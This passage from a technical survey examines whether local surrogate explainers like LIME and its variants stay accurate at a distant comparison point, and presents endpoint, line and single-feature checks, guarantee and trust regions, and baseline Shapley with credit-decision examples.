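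Narrowing the kernel too far can reduce every coefficient to zero. This happened at a kernel width of 0.1 when Gaudel and colleagues ran LIME without binning on a random forest trained on wine data. So few of LIME's samples land near x that a narrow kernel puts almost all the weight on x itself, and a regression on effectively one point can only return a constant. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. For the two wines they examined in detail, the surrogate explained at most 60% of the variation in the forest's output at any width.

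Gaudel and colleagues' method avoids the empty explanations by narrowing the sampling itself. As the width shrinks, its coefficients approach the slopes of f at x. They defend those slopes as a meaningful explanation, but explicitly for the case with no reference instance. When there is a reference instance, the slopes at x are the wrong quantity, for the reasons above. For random forests, the method returns zeros once the neighbourhood is small enough, which Gaudel and colleagues call useless explanations.

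With binning, even the relative sizes of the coefficients can mislead. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on f = 10x₁ − 10x₂ with eight further features that had no effect. The two slopes are equally steep, but LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient disappeared. They advise against reading much into the size of the coefficients. Since these errors occur even when f is linear, they expect more complicated models to be worse. They think their results would carry over to a nonlinear f whose second derivatives are bounded near x, as long as the kernel isn't too wide. That extension would not cover a comparison with a distant point, which also depends on the second derivatives farther from x.

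How local an explanation should be depends on the question. In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) use a model whose output is 2x₂² when x₁ is above zero and −x₂² otherwise. With x₂ fixed at 2, the output drops from 8 to −4 when x₁ falls to zero. They expect a local explanation to give x₁ less importance the further x is from this jump. But LIME gives x₁ the same importance at any distance on either side of the jump, which they take as evidence that it describes the model's global behaviour.

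For a comparison across the jump, however, constant importance is correct. If x = (0.5, 2) and r = (−1, 2), the difference is 12 and x₁ accounts for all of it. The same is true if x moves to (2, 2), so an explanation that gave x₁ less importance farther from the jump would understate its contribution. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also tried a local linear fit. When x₁ was between −0.4 and 0, it gave x₂ a positive attribution even though raising x₂ lowers the output there, presumably because the neighbourhood extended across the jump to where x₂ has the opposite effect.

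A single width is also unlikely to suit every point being explained. Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues, in *MASALA*, divide the range of each feature into regions where the model's output is roughly linear, and fit the surrogate to the cases that share all of x's regions. Porcari, Breschi and Formentin, in *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, tune the kernel width automatically because they find no systematic guidelines for setting it. Both approaches could describe the model better around x. But if r lies outside x's linear region, a surrogate correctly limited to that region contains no information about how the model behaves between the region's edge and r. Anwar and colleagues judge fidelity only by the gap between f and the surrogate at x, averaged over 20 cases. A surrogate that returned the constant f(x) would get a perfect score, even though all its coefficients would be zero.

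Sarpong and Commey describe locality as a modelling assumption about which perturbations should stand in for nearby counterfactuals. When x is compared with a chosen point r, the relevant inputs are those between the two, and no kernel width selects them.

### Better samples and curved surrogates

Defenders of local surrogates can reply that these are faults of LIME's sampling and of straight lines, and that better versions fix both. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, present one of the more thoroughly tested versions, called HF-LIME. It changes two things:

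1. It samples directly around x. For each sample it picks a random direction and then a random distance, with probabilities that match LIME's kernel, so it needs no weights afterwards.
2. It replaces the linear surrogate with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). These add up hinge functions such as max(0, xₖ − t), which are zero up to a point t and then rise in a straight line. The sum can bend where the model bends, and products of hinges can represent interactions.

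Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME on five datasets, three types of model and six kernel widths. For each explained case x, they generated 50,000 new samples around x and measured the surrogate's root mean squared error against the model's predicted probability. They compared this error with that of LIME and with that of LEMON, a method by Collaris and colleagues (2023) that uses the same improved sampling but keeps a linear surrogate. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's.

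The results for a neural network on the credit dataset, which has 15 features, show how the error changes with the width of the neighbourhood:

| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.153 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| 1.0 | 0.269 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| 2.9 (LIME's default) | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| 4.0 | 0.876 | 0.348 | 0.330 |

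HF-LIME has the lowest error in every row, but its error at the default width is 0.308, which is 34 times its error at the narrowest width. That is very large for a probability, and larger than many of the differences a lender has to explain. Nearly all of the improvement at the default width comes from the sampling, which cuts the error from 0.650 to 0.321 before the curved surrogate reduces it to 0.308. The curved surrogate helps more with the random forest on the same data, where at that width the sampling cuts the error from 0.320 to 0.145 and the curved surrogate reduces it to 0.090.

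The pattern has exceptions. For a naive Bayes classifier (a simple probabilistic model) on the liver dataset, HF-LIME's error rises to 0.175 at a width of 0.5 and falls to 0.003 at 4.0, possibly because the model gives almost the same probability to everything far from x, so a nearly constant surrogate can score well. HF-LIME also does worse than LEMON in two of the 90 combinations, although Shrestha and colleagues describe it as consistently the best.

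An earlier version of the work, *Improving Local Fidelity Through Sampling and Modeling Nonlinearity* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), calls the method m-LIME and reports reductions of 69.2% compared with LIME and 37.4% compared with LEMON. It covers three of the same five datasets, and its figures for them are identical, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Neither version tests a distant comparison point. The wide settings do produce samples far from x. With 15 features and the default width, a typical sample is about 11 units away, or 11 standard deviations if the features are scaled as in LIME. But the samples lie in random directions, and almost none are near any particular r an analyst might choose. The tests average the surrogate's errors over all the samples and never compare its estimate of f(x) − f(r) with the true difference.

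Another problem is that HF-LIME takes each hinge function's coefficient as its contribution at x, then adds up the coefficients that involve the same feature. But a hinge that starts at a value above xₖ has no effect on the surrogate's output at x, whatever its coefficient. To explain a difference, the analyst would have to ignore these contributions and work out how much each term of the surrogate changes between r and x. If the surrogate contains products of hinges, the analyst must also decide how to divide the interactions among features, just as with the original model.

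Other recent methods also use nonlinear surrogates. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses neural decision trees, and *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* uses piecewise linear functions anchored at x. Both report higher fidelity than LIME. *SymTorch* (2026) compares LIME with a nonlinear surrogate called SLIME on eight datasets, explaining five points in each. SLIME was much more accurate, but the test points in this comparison came from the same neighbourhood as the points used for fitting.

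*ABLE* (2025) follows the field's usual standard in defining fidelity as accuracy in the immediate vicinity of the explained point, x. A surrogate can be excellent by that definition and still be wrong about the comparison point, r. The improved methods respond well to the complaint that LIME describes the area around x badly, and they are worth using when r is in that area. Their published scores don't justify using them when r is further away.

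### Changes in the output and changes in the coefficients

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) provides some related evidence on whether LIME's coefficients follow the model's output. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year and then left it unchanged, but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before passing their data to the forest. The six sets of bands divided ages into three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people with unbinned LIME and with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values relative to a sample of other people.

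Switching to age bands changed both the predicted probabilities and the importance of age in the explanations. With SHAP, people whose probability changed more also tended to have a larger change in the contribution of age, with a rank correlation between 0.42 and 0.76 depending on the bands. With LIME, the correlation was about 0.10, ranging from −0.16 to 0.24.

Completeness may explain part of this gap, because when the difference to be explained changes, at least one SHAP contribution must change too. A LIME coefficient is a slope and need not change, because the surrogate's constant term can absorb a change in the level of the output. Patel accepts that the gap may therefore be partly a matter of definition. Noise may also contribute, because in four of the six versions LIME's coefficient for age changed no more than it did between two runs of LIME on the same data. LIME may also have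 smoothed over the steps between age bands by fitting a straight line across several of them.

Patel's experiment changed one feature, by an average of 6.4 years with the coarsest bands, and the median change in probability was at most 0.005. Because the inputs weren't far apart, the experiment doesn't measure how badly LIME does over long distances. It also used only one dataset and one model. Its results still fit the view that LIME's coefficients aren't designed to account for changes in output.

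The experiment also shows that a linear fit can be loose even in LIME's own neighbourhood. LIME reports an R² score with each explanation, and the median was 0.545, so the surrogate typically captured just over half of the weighted variation in the forest's output. The median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all six versions, including the one with three equal-width bands, where the age coefficient changed by about three times the variation between runs.

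## Testing whether a local explanation reaches the comparison point

An analyst can test whether a local surrogate g is accurate at r by querying the model and comparing its outputs with g's, without knowing how curved the model is. The simplest check takes one query, more thorough checks take a few dozen, and mapping the whole region where an explanation holds can take hundreds of thousands.

### Checking the two endpoints

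The single-query check compares the surrogate's predicted difference, g(x) − g(r), with the true difference, f(x) − f(r). The analyst already has f(x), so only f(r) requires a new query. In the running example, the tangent at x predicts a difference of 3 and the true difference is 1, so the tangent fails the check.

Checking the linear model's output at each point separately also helps, because equal errors at x and r cancel out in the difference. The model fitted halfway between the two points with a width of 0.5 predicts the correct difference of 1, but both of its outputs are 0.25 too low. It gives 0.75 at x and −0.25 at r, where the true outputs are 1 and 0.

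Errors at x itself are common with LIME. White and Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, tested LIME on an example from its online tutorial, a random forest that classifies iris flowers. In about 20% of explanations, the surrogate's output differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, also find that LIME's linear model systematically fails to match f(x), and their method forces the two to match.

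An analyst could force the surrogate to match f(r) as well, but it would then always pass the endpoint check, whether or not the explanation was good. If x and r differ in two or more features, infinitely many linear models match both outputs, and they divide the difference between those outputs among the features differently.

Some published metrics also test a surrogate away from x. The LEAF framework, by Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, includes one called prescriptivity, which tests the surrogate at the nearest point where it predicts a change of class. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) generalises this to

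1 − ‖f(x + h) − g(x + h)‖ / C

where h is the shift away from x and C scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Setting h = r − x gives a score for the surrogate's output at r. A good score at some other distant point is no evidence about r.

### Checking points along the line

Querying the model at a few points on the straight line from r to x shows how far from x the explanation stays accurate. In the running example, these points are (t, t), with t = 0 at r and t = 1 at x. The model's output is t³ and the tangent's is 3t − 2.

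| t | Model | Tangent at x | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

An analyst who accepts an error of 0.1 can use the tangent down to about t = 0.81, which is less than a fifth of the way to r.

Checking points along the line can also reveal some surrogates that get the total right by luck. The halfway fit is too low by 0.25 at both ends and too high by 0.125 in the middle, so it doesn't match the model along the line. A check at only a few points can still miss a narrow jump.

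### Changing one feature at a time

A surrogate can match the model everywhere on the line between x and r and still divide the difference wrongly between the features. For example, let f = x₁² − x₂², with x = (1, 1) and r = (0, 0). The model outputs 0 at both points, so the difference is 0. The tangent at x has slopes of 2 and −2, so it also predicts a difference of 0, and it agrees with the model at every point between x and r.

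Because this model is additive, its contributions are unambiguous, at 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The tangent gives 2 and −2, which doubles both contributions, but the errors cancel in the sum. The same can happen in a credit file when some features count for the applicant and others against.

Changing one feature at a time reveals the error. If x₁ alone moves from 1 to 0, the model's output falls by 1, while the tangent predicts a fall of 2. For the full check, the analyst starts at x and replaces each feature in turn with its value from r, then starts at r and replaces each feature in turn with its value from x. With 23 features this takes 46 queries, compared with the 5,000 that LIME makes by default.

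If changing a feature has the same effect starting from x as starting from r, a surrogate should reproduce that effect. If every feature's effect is the same from both points and the effects add up to f(x) − f(r), the model behaves like an additive one on these queries. The analyst then already has the contributions and doesn't need the surrogate.

If a feature's effect differs between the two ends, the features interact and no linear surrogate can match both effects. In the running example, each feature adds 1 if it changes last and 0 if it changes first. The tangent's coefficient for x₂ is 1, which matches only the effect of changing last. The analyst needs a rule for dividing the interaction between the features, which a better linear fit won't provide.

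Single-feature changes can also miss an interaction completely. Suppose a model outputs 1 (decline) for anyone with at least two of three warning signs and 0 for everyone else. The declined applicant has all three signs and the approved one has none. Removing any one sign from the declined applicant doesn't change the output, and neither does adding one to the approved applicant. All six effects are zero, although the two applicants' outputs differ by 1. A surrogate with three zero coefficients would pass the single-feature check and fail the endpoint check, so it makes sense to run both.

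### Predicting the change that flips a decision

White and Garcez built a similar check into a method called CLEAR (Counterfactual Local Explanations via Regression). CLEAR changes each feature of x in turn, keeping the others fixed, until the model's classification flips. It then fits a regression around x and uses it to estimate the same change. The gap between the actual and estimated changes is the fidelity error. For one patient with a predicted diabetes probability of 0.69, the regression estimated that glucose had to fall by 0.512 to bring the probability down to 0.5. It actually had to fall by 0.557, so the error was 0.045.

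CLEAR also fits its regression differently from LIME. It selects about 200 artificial inputs, balanced between the classes, to cover the space from x to just beyond the decision boundary. The regression must pass through f(x), and it can include squares and interactions. CLEAR can also add the points where the classification changes, giving them ten times the normal weight.

White and Garcez tested both methods on five datasets, with 100 cases from each. Their score is the percentage of estimated changes with an error below 0.25:

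| Dataset | LIME | CLEAR | CLEAR with boundary points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 26% | 80% | 80% |
| Iris | 30% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 20% | 57% | 77% |
| Credit card default | 12% | 39% | 55% |
| Breast cancer | 14% | 54% | 81% |

White and Garcez gave LIME favourable settings, with 15,000 samples, no binning and several kernel widths. The middle column is the fairer comparison, because in the last column CLEAR fits its regression to the same points it then predicts. Even without those points, CLEAR leads by about 42 percentage points on average. White and Garcez accept that LIME wasn't designed for this task, but argue that a good explanation should be able to answer such questions.

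CLEAR's results also show why a good overall fit isn't enough. In one experiment on the Adult data, its regression had an adjusted R² of 0.97 and classified 98% of cases correctly, but only 59% of its estimated changes were within 0.25. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, lists R² in the neighbourhood among useful checks for local surrogates, but adds that the metric should match the purpose of the explanation. Neighbourhood R² isn't the right test if the purpose is to compare x with r.

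A high CLEAR score wouldn't show that the explanation reaches r either. The score covers changes to only one feature at a time, and only as far as the decision boundary, but r may differ from x in many features and lie well beyond the boundary.

### Guarantee regions

A lender with many comparison points might prefer to know in advance where each explanation holds, but explanations often come without this information. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) points out that it is then unclear whether a local linear model applies to another point.

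Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, describe the region as a box around x, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. To see whether r is inside, the analyst compares its features with the limits. The surrogate counts as faithful at a point if its output is within a chosen tolerance ε of the model's. The algorithm builds the box in stages:

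1. It finds an interval for each feature alone, with the other features fixed at their values in x.
2. It merges these intervals into boxes for larger and larger groups of features, adding one feature at a time. The limits it has already found restrict each new search.
3. At each merge it samples points, marks where the surrogate is faithful, and looks for the largest box around x that contains no unfaithful point.
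4. It tests that box on fresh random samples. If the surrogate fails at even one of them, the algorithm adds the failures to its list and searches again.

The algorithm guarantees with 99% confidence that the surrogate is faithful in at least 99% of the box's volume. A single test at those levels needs at least 459 samples without a failure, and the algorithm uses more because it runs many tests. In practice, the surrogates were faithful in about 99.99% of their boxes' volume.

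A box that contains both x and r also contains the line between them and every hybrid input, which takes some feature values from x and the rest from r. If the surrogate is within ε of the model at all the hybrid inputs, then the effect of changing any feature from its value in r to its value in x is within 2ε of its coefficient times the difference between those values, whatever other features have already changed. A small enough ε would justify using the surrogate's contributions, even if the model has slight interactions. The guarantee is a little weaker, because it covers 99% of the box's volume and a particular hybrid input could be in the remaining 1%.

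Havasi and colleagues standardised the features and tested the method on random forests, with 20 cases per dataset. The side lengths below are therefore in standard deviations. They are geometric averages calculated from the reported volumes.

| Dataset | Features | Model queries per box | Typical side of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | 16,000 | 2.2 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 52,000 | 3.0 |
| Boston housing | 13 | 75,000 | 2.6 |
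| Wine | 13 | 70,000 | 3.6 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 245,000 | 5.0 |

These boxes are surprisingly large, but the test was lenient. It accepted the surrogate wherever the surrogate and the model predicted the same class, even if one gave a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95. If the classes differed, it still accepted a gap of up to 10 percentage points between their probabilities. An analyst who wants to explain a numerical difference has to apply a numerical tolerance everywhere, which would probably make the boxes smaller.

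The boxes may also be smaller than necessary. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of queries needed even to approximate the largest box grows exponentially with the number of features, and is on the order of 155 million for 30 features. Their algorithm finds a good box, though not necessarily the largest, so the surrogate may still be accurate at a point outside it. On artificial data with five clusters, the box for a linear surrogate covered 82% of the explained point's cluster with two features and 53% with ten.

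A box can also show that a coefficient is wrong. Havasi and colleagues tested surrogates that gave one feature a coefficient of zero against two models, one that used the feature and one that ignored it. The box was much shorter along that feature when the model used it.

### Certified trust regions

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm, Ecertify, that looks for the largest cube centred on x in which the surrogate is accurate everywhere. The surrogate counts as accurate where its fidelity, 1 − |f − g|, is not below a threshold. Ecertify tries cubes of different half-widths (the distance from x to each face). After a success it tries a larger cube, and after a failure it tries a size between the failed cube and the last one that passed. To test a cube, it samples points outside the part that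 has already passed and looks for fidelity below the threshold.

The simplest version samples uniformly. Two others pick random centres and sample around them, and one of these concentrates on the centres with the worst results so far, which helps when there are thousands of features. Each cube takes at most Q queries. Dhurandhar and colleagues varied Q from 10 to 10,000 and tried 10 cubes per explanation, so each explanation took at most 100 to 100,000 queries, depending on Q.

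The guarantee covers every point in the cube, but only with a certain probability. If the surrogate fails in a fraction F of the volume searched, the probability that Q uniform samples all miss the failures is at most e^(−QF). When F is 0.1%, that bound is 37% for 1,000 samples and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The analyst doesn't know F, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate the probability from the sampled fidelities.

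One of the paper's artificial examples shows how quickly a cube can shrink as features are added. Around x, the model has a slope of 1 in every feature, while the explanation's slope is 0.75. In a corner of the cube, the errors from all d features add up to 0.25 × d × the half-width. The threshold of 0.75 allows an error of 0.25, so the half-width can be at most 1/d. With 10,000 queries per cube, the uniform version found half-widths of 0.1 for 10 features and 0.01 for 100, both correct.

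The worst corner determines the size of the cube, so the explanation may still be accurate outside the cube in other directions. In the same example with 10 features, a comparison point that differs from x by 1 in a single feature is ten of the cube's half-widths away, but the error there is only 0.25.

An error of 0.25 is far too large for many comparisons. Nair and colleagues' borderline applicant had a default probability only 0.278 above that of the comparison point. Errors of 0.25 in opposite directions at the two ends would add up to an error of 0.5 in the difference.

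A wide cube doesn't always mean a good explanation, because a surrogate that is mediocre everywhere can get one if the threshold is low enough. On the HELOC credit data, LIME's cubes were typically much wider than SHAP's. But in one case LIME's fidelity was only 0.87 at x, and in another it was below 0.75, so there was no cube. SHAP usually had a fidelity of 1 at x but lost accuracy sooner with distance from x.

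### Other ways to map the region

*GLEAMS* (2024) divides the whole input space into boxes and fits a linear model in each. It keeps splitting until the R² in a box exceeds 0.95 or too few points remain. An analyst can check whether x and r share a box, although R² measures average fit and doesn't guarantee accuracy at either point.

Later work has not solved the problem of distant comparison points. Koriche and colleagues prove an error bound for their linear explanations, but it applies to inputs that get the same score as x from the explanation, and a useful r normally gets a different one. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) notes that methods for certifying explanations barely exist, and proposes using conformal bounds, which don't assume a particular data distribution, to find the conditions under which an explanation stays faithful and stable.

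All the checks described so far require querying the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) study what outsiders can verify from only a sample of decisions and explanations. They prove that the amount of data needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population inside the region each explanation is supposed to cover. That share can be tiny. In their example, where the data lie on three concentric spheres, a linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is wrong for at least a sixth of its region unless the region contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 10 features, that is about one case in 20,000. Declined applicants, even as a group, therefore can't realistically run these checks, but the lender or an auditor with access to the model can.

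### Deciding what to do

Any pass mark is a judgement, including the 0.25 in CLEAR, the 10 percentage points in the guarantee regions and the 0.75 in the trust regions. It makes more sense to base the tolerance on what the explanation is for. A lender mainly needs the right reasons in the right order. In Nair and colleagues' borderline case, the two leading reasons contributed about 1.9 and 1.0 in log-odds, so an error of up to 0.4 in each couldn't change their order. If the two were only 0.1 apart, the surrogate would have to be much more accurate.

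After setting a tolerance, the analyst can start with the endpoint check, which takes one query and will probably rule out most bad surrogates for a distant r. If the surrogate passes, the analyst should then test it at the points along the line and on single-feature changes from both ends. If it passes those tests too, the local explanation is good enough to keep.

If the surrogate fails the test, the analyst can move r closer if the question allows it, for example from an ideal customer to someone just past the threshold. But trying one r after another until the surrogate passes would change the question to suit the method. If r cannot move, the analyst should drop the surrogate and divide the difference in predictions among the features using a method that queries the model between the two points.

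## Dividing the difference by swapping features: baseline Shapley

If a surrogate fitted at x isn't accurate at r, the analyst can query the model itself at hybrid inputs, which combine values from x and r. Two features allow four combinations, including x and r themselves, and Nair and colleagues build their method up from this case. In the running example, f = x₁²x₂, the four outputs are:

| | x₂ = 0, as in r | x₂ = 1, as in x |
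|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, as in r | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1, as in x | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the analyst starts at r and swaps in the values from x one at a time. If x₁ goes first, the output stays at 0 and x₂ then adds 1, so the contributions are (0, 1). If x₂ goes first, the contributions are (1, 0). The question gives no reason to prefer either order, so Nair and colleagues average the two results, which gives each feature ½.

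For any function of two features, the contribution of the first is

½ [f(x₁, r₂) − f(r₁, r₂)] + ½ [f(x₁, x₂) − f(r₁, x₂)]

The first bracket is what feature 1 adds if it changes first, and the second is what it adds if it changes last.

In the invented scorecard with the product term, averaging the results from the two swap orders splits the term's 1.8 into 0.6 for the debt ratio and 1.2 for missed payments. The rest of the scorecard adds 1.6 for the debt ratio and 1.5 for missed payments in either order, so the totals are 2.2 and 2.7, which add up to the full difference of 4.9.

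If the features don't interact, each one adds the same amount in either order, so the average is that amount and there is no dispute about each feature's share, however curved the model is. In the scorecard that stops counting missed payments after the third, swapping attributes exactly 1.5 to missed payments, while the tangents at both applicants give the wrong amount.

The calculation ignores the function's values between the four corners of the table. It would also give ½ to each feature for x₁x₂ or x₁¹⁰x₂, because those functions have the same four outputs. Integrated gradients, the subject of the next section, uses the points in between and divides the difference in the running example another way.

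### The general formula

Three features can be swapped in six orders. The model from the previous section declines anyone with at least two of three warning signs. When an applicant with all three is compared with one who has none, swapping in the second sign moves the output from 0 to 1 in every order. Each sign comes second in two of the six orders, so each contributes ⅓. The single-feature checks missed this because they compared the hybrid inputs only with x and r, not with each other.

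For K features, the contribution of feature k is

φₖ = Σ |S|! (K − |S| − 1)! / K! × [f(S and k from x, the rest from r) − f(S from x, the rest from r)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out k, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The factor in front of the bracket is the share of all K! orders in which exactly the features in S come before k. With three features, the weight is ⅓ when k changes first, ⅓ when it changes last, and ⅙ for each of the two features that can come before it when it changes second.

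This is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, named the version with a single comparison point baseline Shapley. Equation 11 in Nair and colleagues' paper is the correct formula to implement. Their equation 12, which adapts it to credit decisions, misprints the (K − |S| − 1)! in the weight as (K − |S|)!. On a linear model with ten features, the misprinted weights would make every contribution 5.5 times too large. Nair and colleagues' reported contributions do add up to the difference between the predictions, so they evidently used the right weights.

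Completeness holds at any distance, for a simple reason. In a given order, each step starts at the hybrid input where the previous step ended. With three features and hybrid inputs h₁ and h₂ along the way, the steps are

[f(h₁) − f(r)] + [f(h₂) − f(h₁)] + [f(x) − f(h₂)]

When the contributions within each order are added, everything cancels except f(x) − f(r). Since the contributions in each order add up to the difference, their averages do too. The argument doesn't use slopes or assume that f is smooth, so it also covers random forests, whose tangents predict no difference. It does require outputs at hybrid inputs, some of which may not resemble any real case. A later section covers this problem.

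### The case for averaging

Completeness alone allows infinitely many divisions. Shapley showed that only one rule satisfies it together with three further conditions, or axioms:

- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Symmetry:** two features that have the same effect whatever else has been swapped get equal contributions.
- **Linearity:** if a model is the sum of two models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions in the two.

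Giving the whole difference to the alphabetically first feature breaks the dummy axiom whenever the model ignores that feature. Swapping features only in alphabetical order satisfies every axiom except symmetry. In the running example, that rule would give (0, 1) only because of the features' names.

Shapley's proof covers players who are either in the game or out of it. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that features such as income vary continuously, and that infinitely many methods then satisfy all four axioms. They add two more axioms to single out baseline Shapley. Affine scale invariance requires that a feature's contribution not depend on its units or zero point, so a temperature has the same contribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Demand monotonicity requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in x, with everything else fixed, never lowers its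 contribution.

Their proof turns attribution into the problem of sharing a joint cost, which economists had already solved. Scale invariance lets them move r to zero and make every feature of x non-negative. They then add a steep enough linear function to f and subtract it again, which lets them write f as the difference between two functions that never decrease. Linearity lets them treat the two functions separately, and a 1999 theorem by Friedman and Moulin gives the unique answer for each. Sundararajan and Najmi leave completeness out of their final statement, but the theorem includes it, and without it a method that gave every feature zero would qualify. The proof assumes bounded slopes, so as it stands it doesn't cover models whose output jumps, although the formula still works on them.

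Demand monotonicity matters to lenders. If a model never lowers the predicted risk when missed payments rise, missed payments shouldn't receive a smaller attribution for an applicant who has more of them. *Explaining Risks* (2025), which studies attribution for financial models, recommends baseline Shapley over other Shapley variants for high-stakes uses because it preserves the axioms better.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) also tried to derive the rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced SHAP, the best-known family of Shapley explanations. They claimed that symmetry was redundant given their other conditions, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample. For the function x₁x₂x₃, swapping the features in a fixed order meets Lundberg and Lee's conditions but gives all the credit to x₃, while the Shapley value gives ⅓ to each feature. *Mathematically rigorous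 proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores a restricted form of symmetry and proves that the Shapley value is then the only rule that meets the conditions.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the Shapley axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and uses causal knowledge instead of treating all feature orders alike. If the analyst knew that x₁ causes x₂ and counted only the order in which x₁ changes first, the attributions in the running example would be (0, 1). But according to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), people rarely know the causal structure.

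A little evidence suggests that people find the average natural. Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to explain simple scores, such as a sickness score of 5 for a fever or a cough alone and 2 for both together. For someone with both, the symptom added first raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, 1. People's answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. But only 30 people answered this question, and 52 answered the study's other question. The average also hides the fact that neither symptom adds 1 in either order.

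### One comparison point or a population

SHAP's contributions usually add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over a background population, rather than to f(x) − f(r). Sarpong and Commey note that the definition of an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. In baseline Shapley, an absent feature takes its value from r. With a background population, absence has two common definitions.

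One way to fill in the missing values is to take them from randomly chosen members of the population, regardless of x's values for the other features. The result is the average of the baseline Shapley contributions over all those members, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also proves. If r is the only member of the population, this gives baseline Shapley again.

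The other definition, which Lundberg and Lee used to define SHAP, averages only over cases that match x on the features already swapped in. This can give credit to features that the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model that outputs y² and ignores a second feature that usually moves with y. When both features equal 5, each gets about 11.25. They found the same problem in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. The matching version gave nonzero contributions to the other seven, while baseline Shapley gave them zero. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, no two patients matched on any feature, and all ten features received identical contributions.

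Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend both population versions over baseline Shapley, because they consider the choice of a single r arbitrary. In one of their examples, the model is linear and r is a row of zeros. Gender contributes nothing to a man's prediction if men are coded as 0, but −10 if they are coded as 1. The matching version can also help reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through features correlated with it.

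That is a good objection to using r as a stand-in for "no information", but it is much weaker when r is already part of the question. If r were a particular woman, recoding gender would change her value along with the man's, and the contribution would stay the same. A lender still has to justify its choice of r, but it has to do that just to ask the question.

### A linear regression with the right answer

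The failure of LIME over long distances might suggest that a linear model can't explain a nonlinear difference. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP shows that it can. Let zₖ be 1 if an input takes feature k from x and 0 if it takes it from r. KernelSHAP fits

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_K z_K

to the model's outputs by weighted least squares. The weight of a hybrid input with s features from x is

(K − 1) / [C(K, s) × s × (K − s)]

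where C(K, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of K. The weight is infinite for s = 0 and s = K, which forces g to match f at both r and x. If the regression includes every hybrid input, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. (KernelSHAP normally averages over a population, so the analyst has to supply r as the only background case.)

In the running example, matching the model's outputs at the two ends requires φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The two remaining hybrid inputs have equal weight and the model outputs 0 at both, so the regression minimises φ₁² + φ₂², which gives φ₁ = φ₂ = ½.

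This regression is still a poor imitation of the model, since it predicts ½ at both hybrid inputs, where the true output is 0. But its coefficients are averages of the effects of swapping each feature, so they don't have to predict the outputs at the hybrid inputs. An average can be correct even if no single effect equals it. A low R² is therefore less of a problem for KernelSHAP than for a surrogate meant to imitate f.

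LIME is poorly suited to a distant comparison because of the inputs and weights it uses. KernelSHAP's weights are symmetrical between x and r. With ten features, a hybrid input that differs from either end in one feature has a weight of 0.1, while one that takes five features from each has a weight of 0.0014. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from x. If the analyst applied LIME's default weights to the four inputs in the running example, least squares would give each feature about 0.61, and the total would be 22% too high. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that game theorists had already fitted additive models to games, and that different weights lead to different known rules for dividing the gains.

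The difference can be large in practice. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a forerunner of the SHAP paper, compared the two approaches on decision trees. LIME reversed the direction of some effects on a tree that used all ten of its features, and changed the size of some effects on a tree that used three of 100. They attribute this to the weights, but they ran LIME's standard software, whose other settings may also have contributed.

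### Nair and colleagues' credit case

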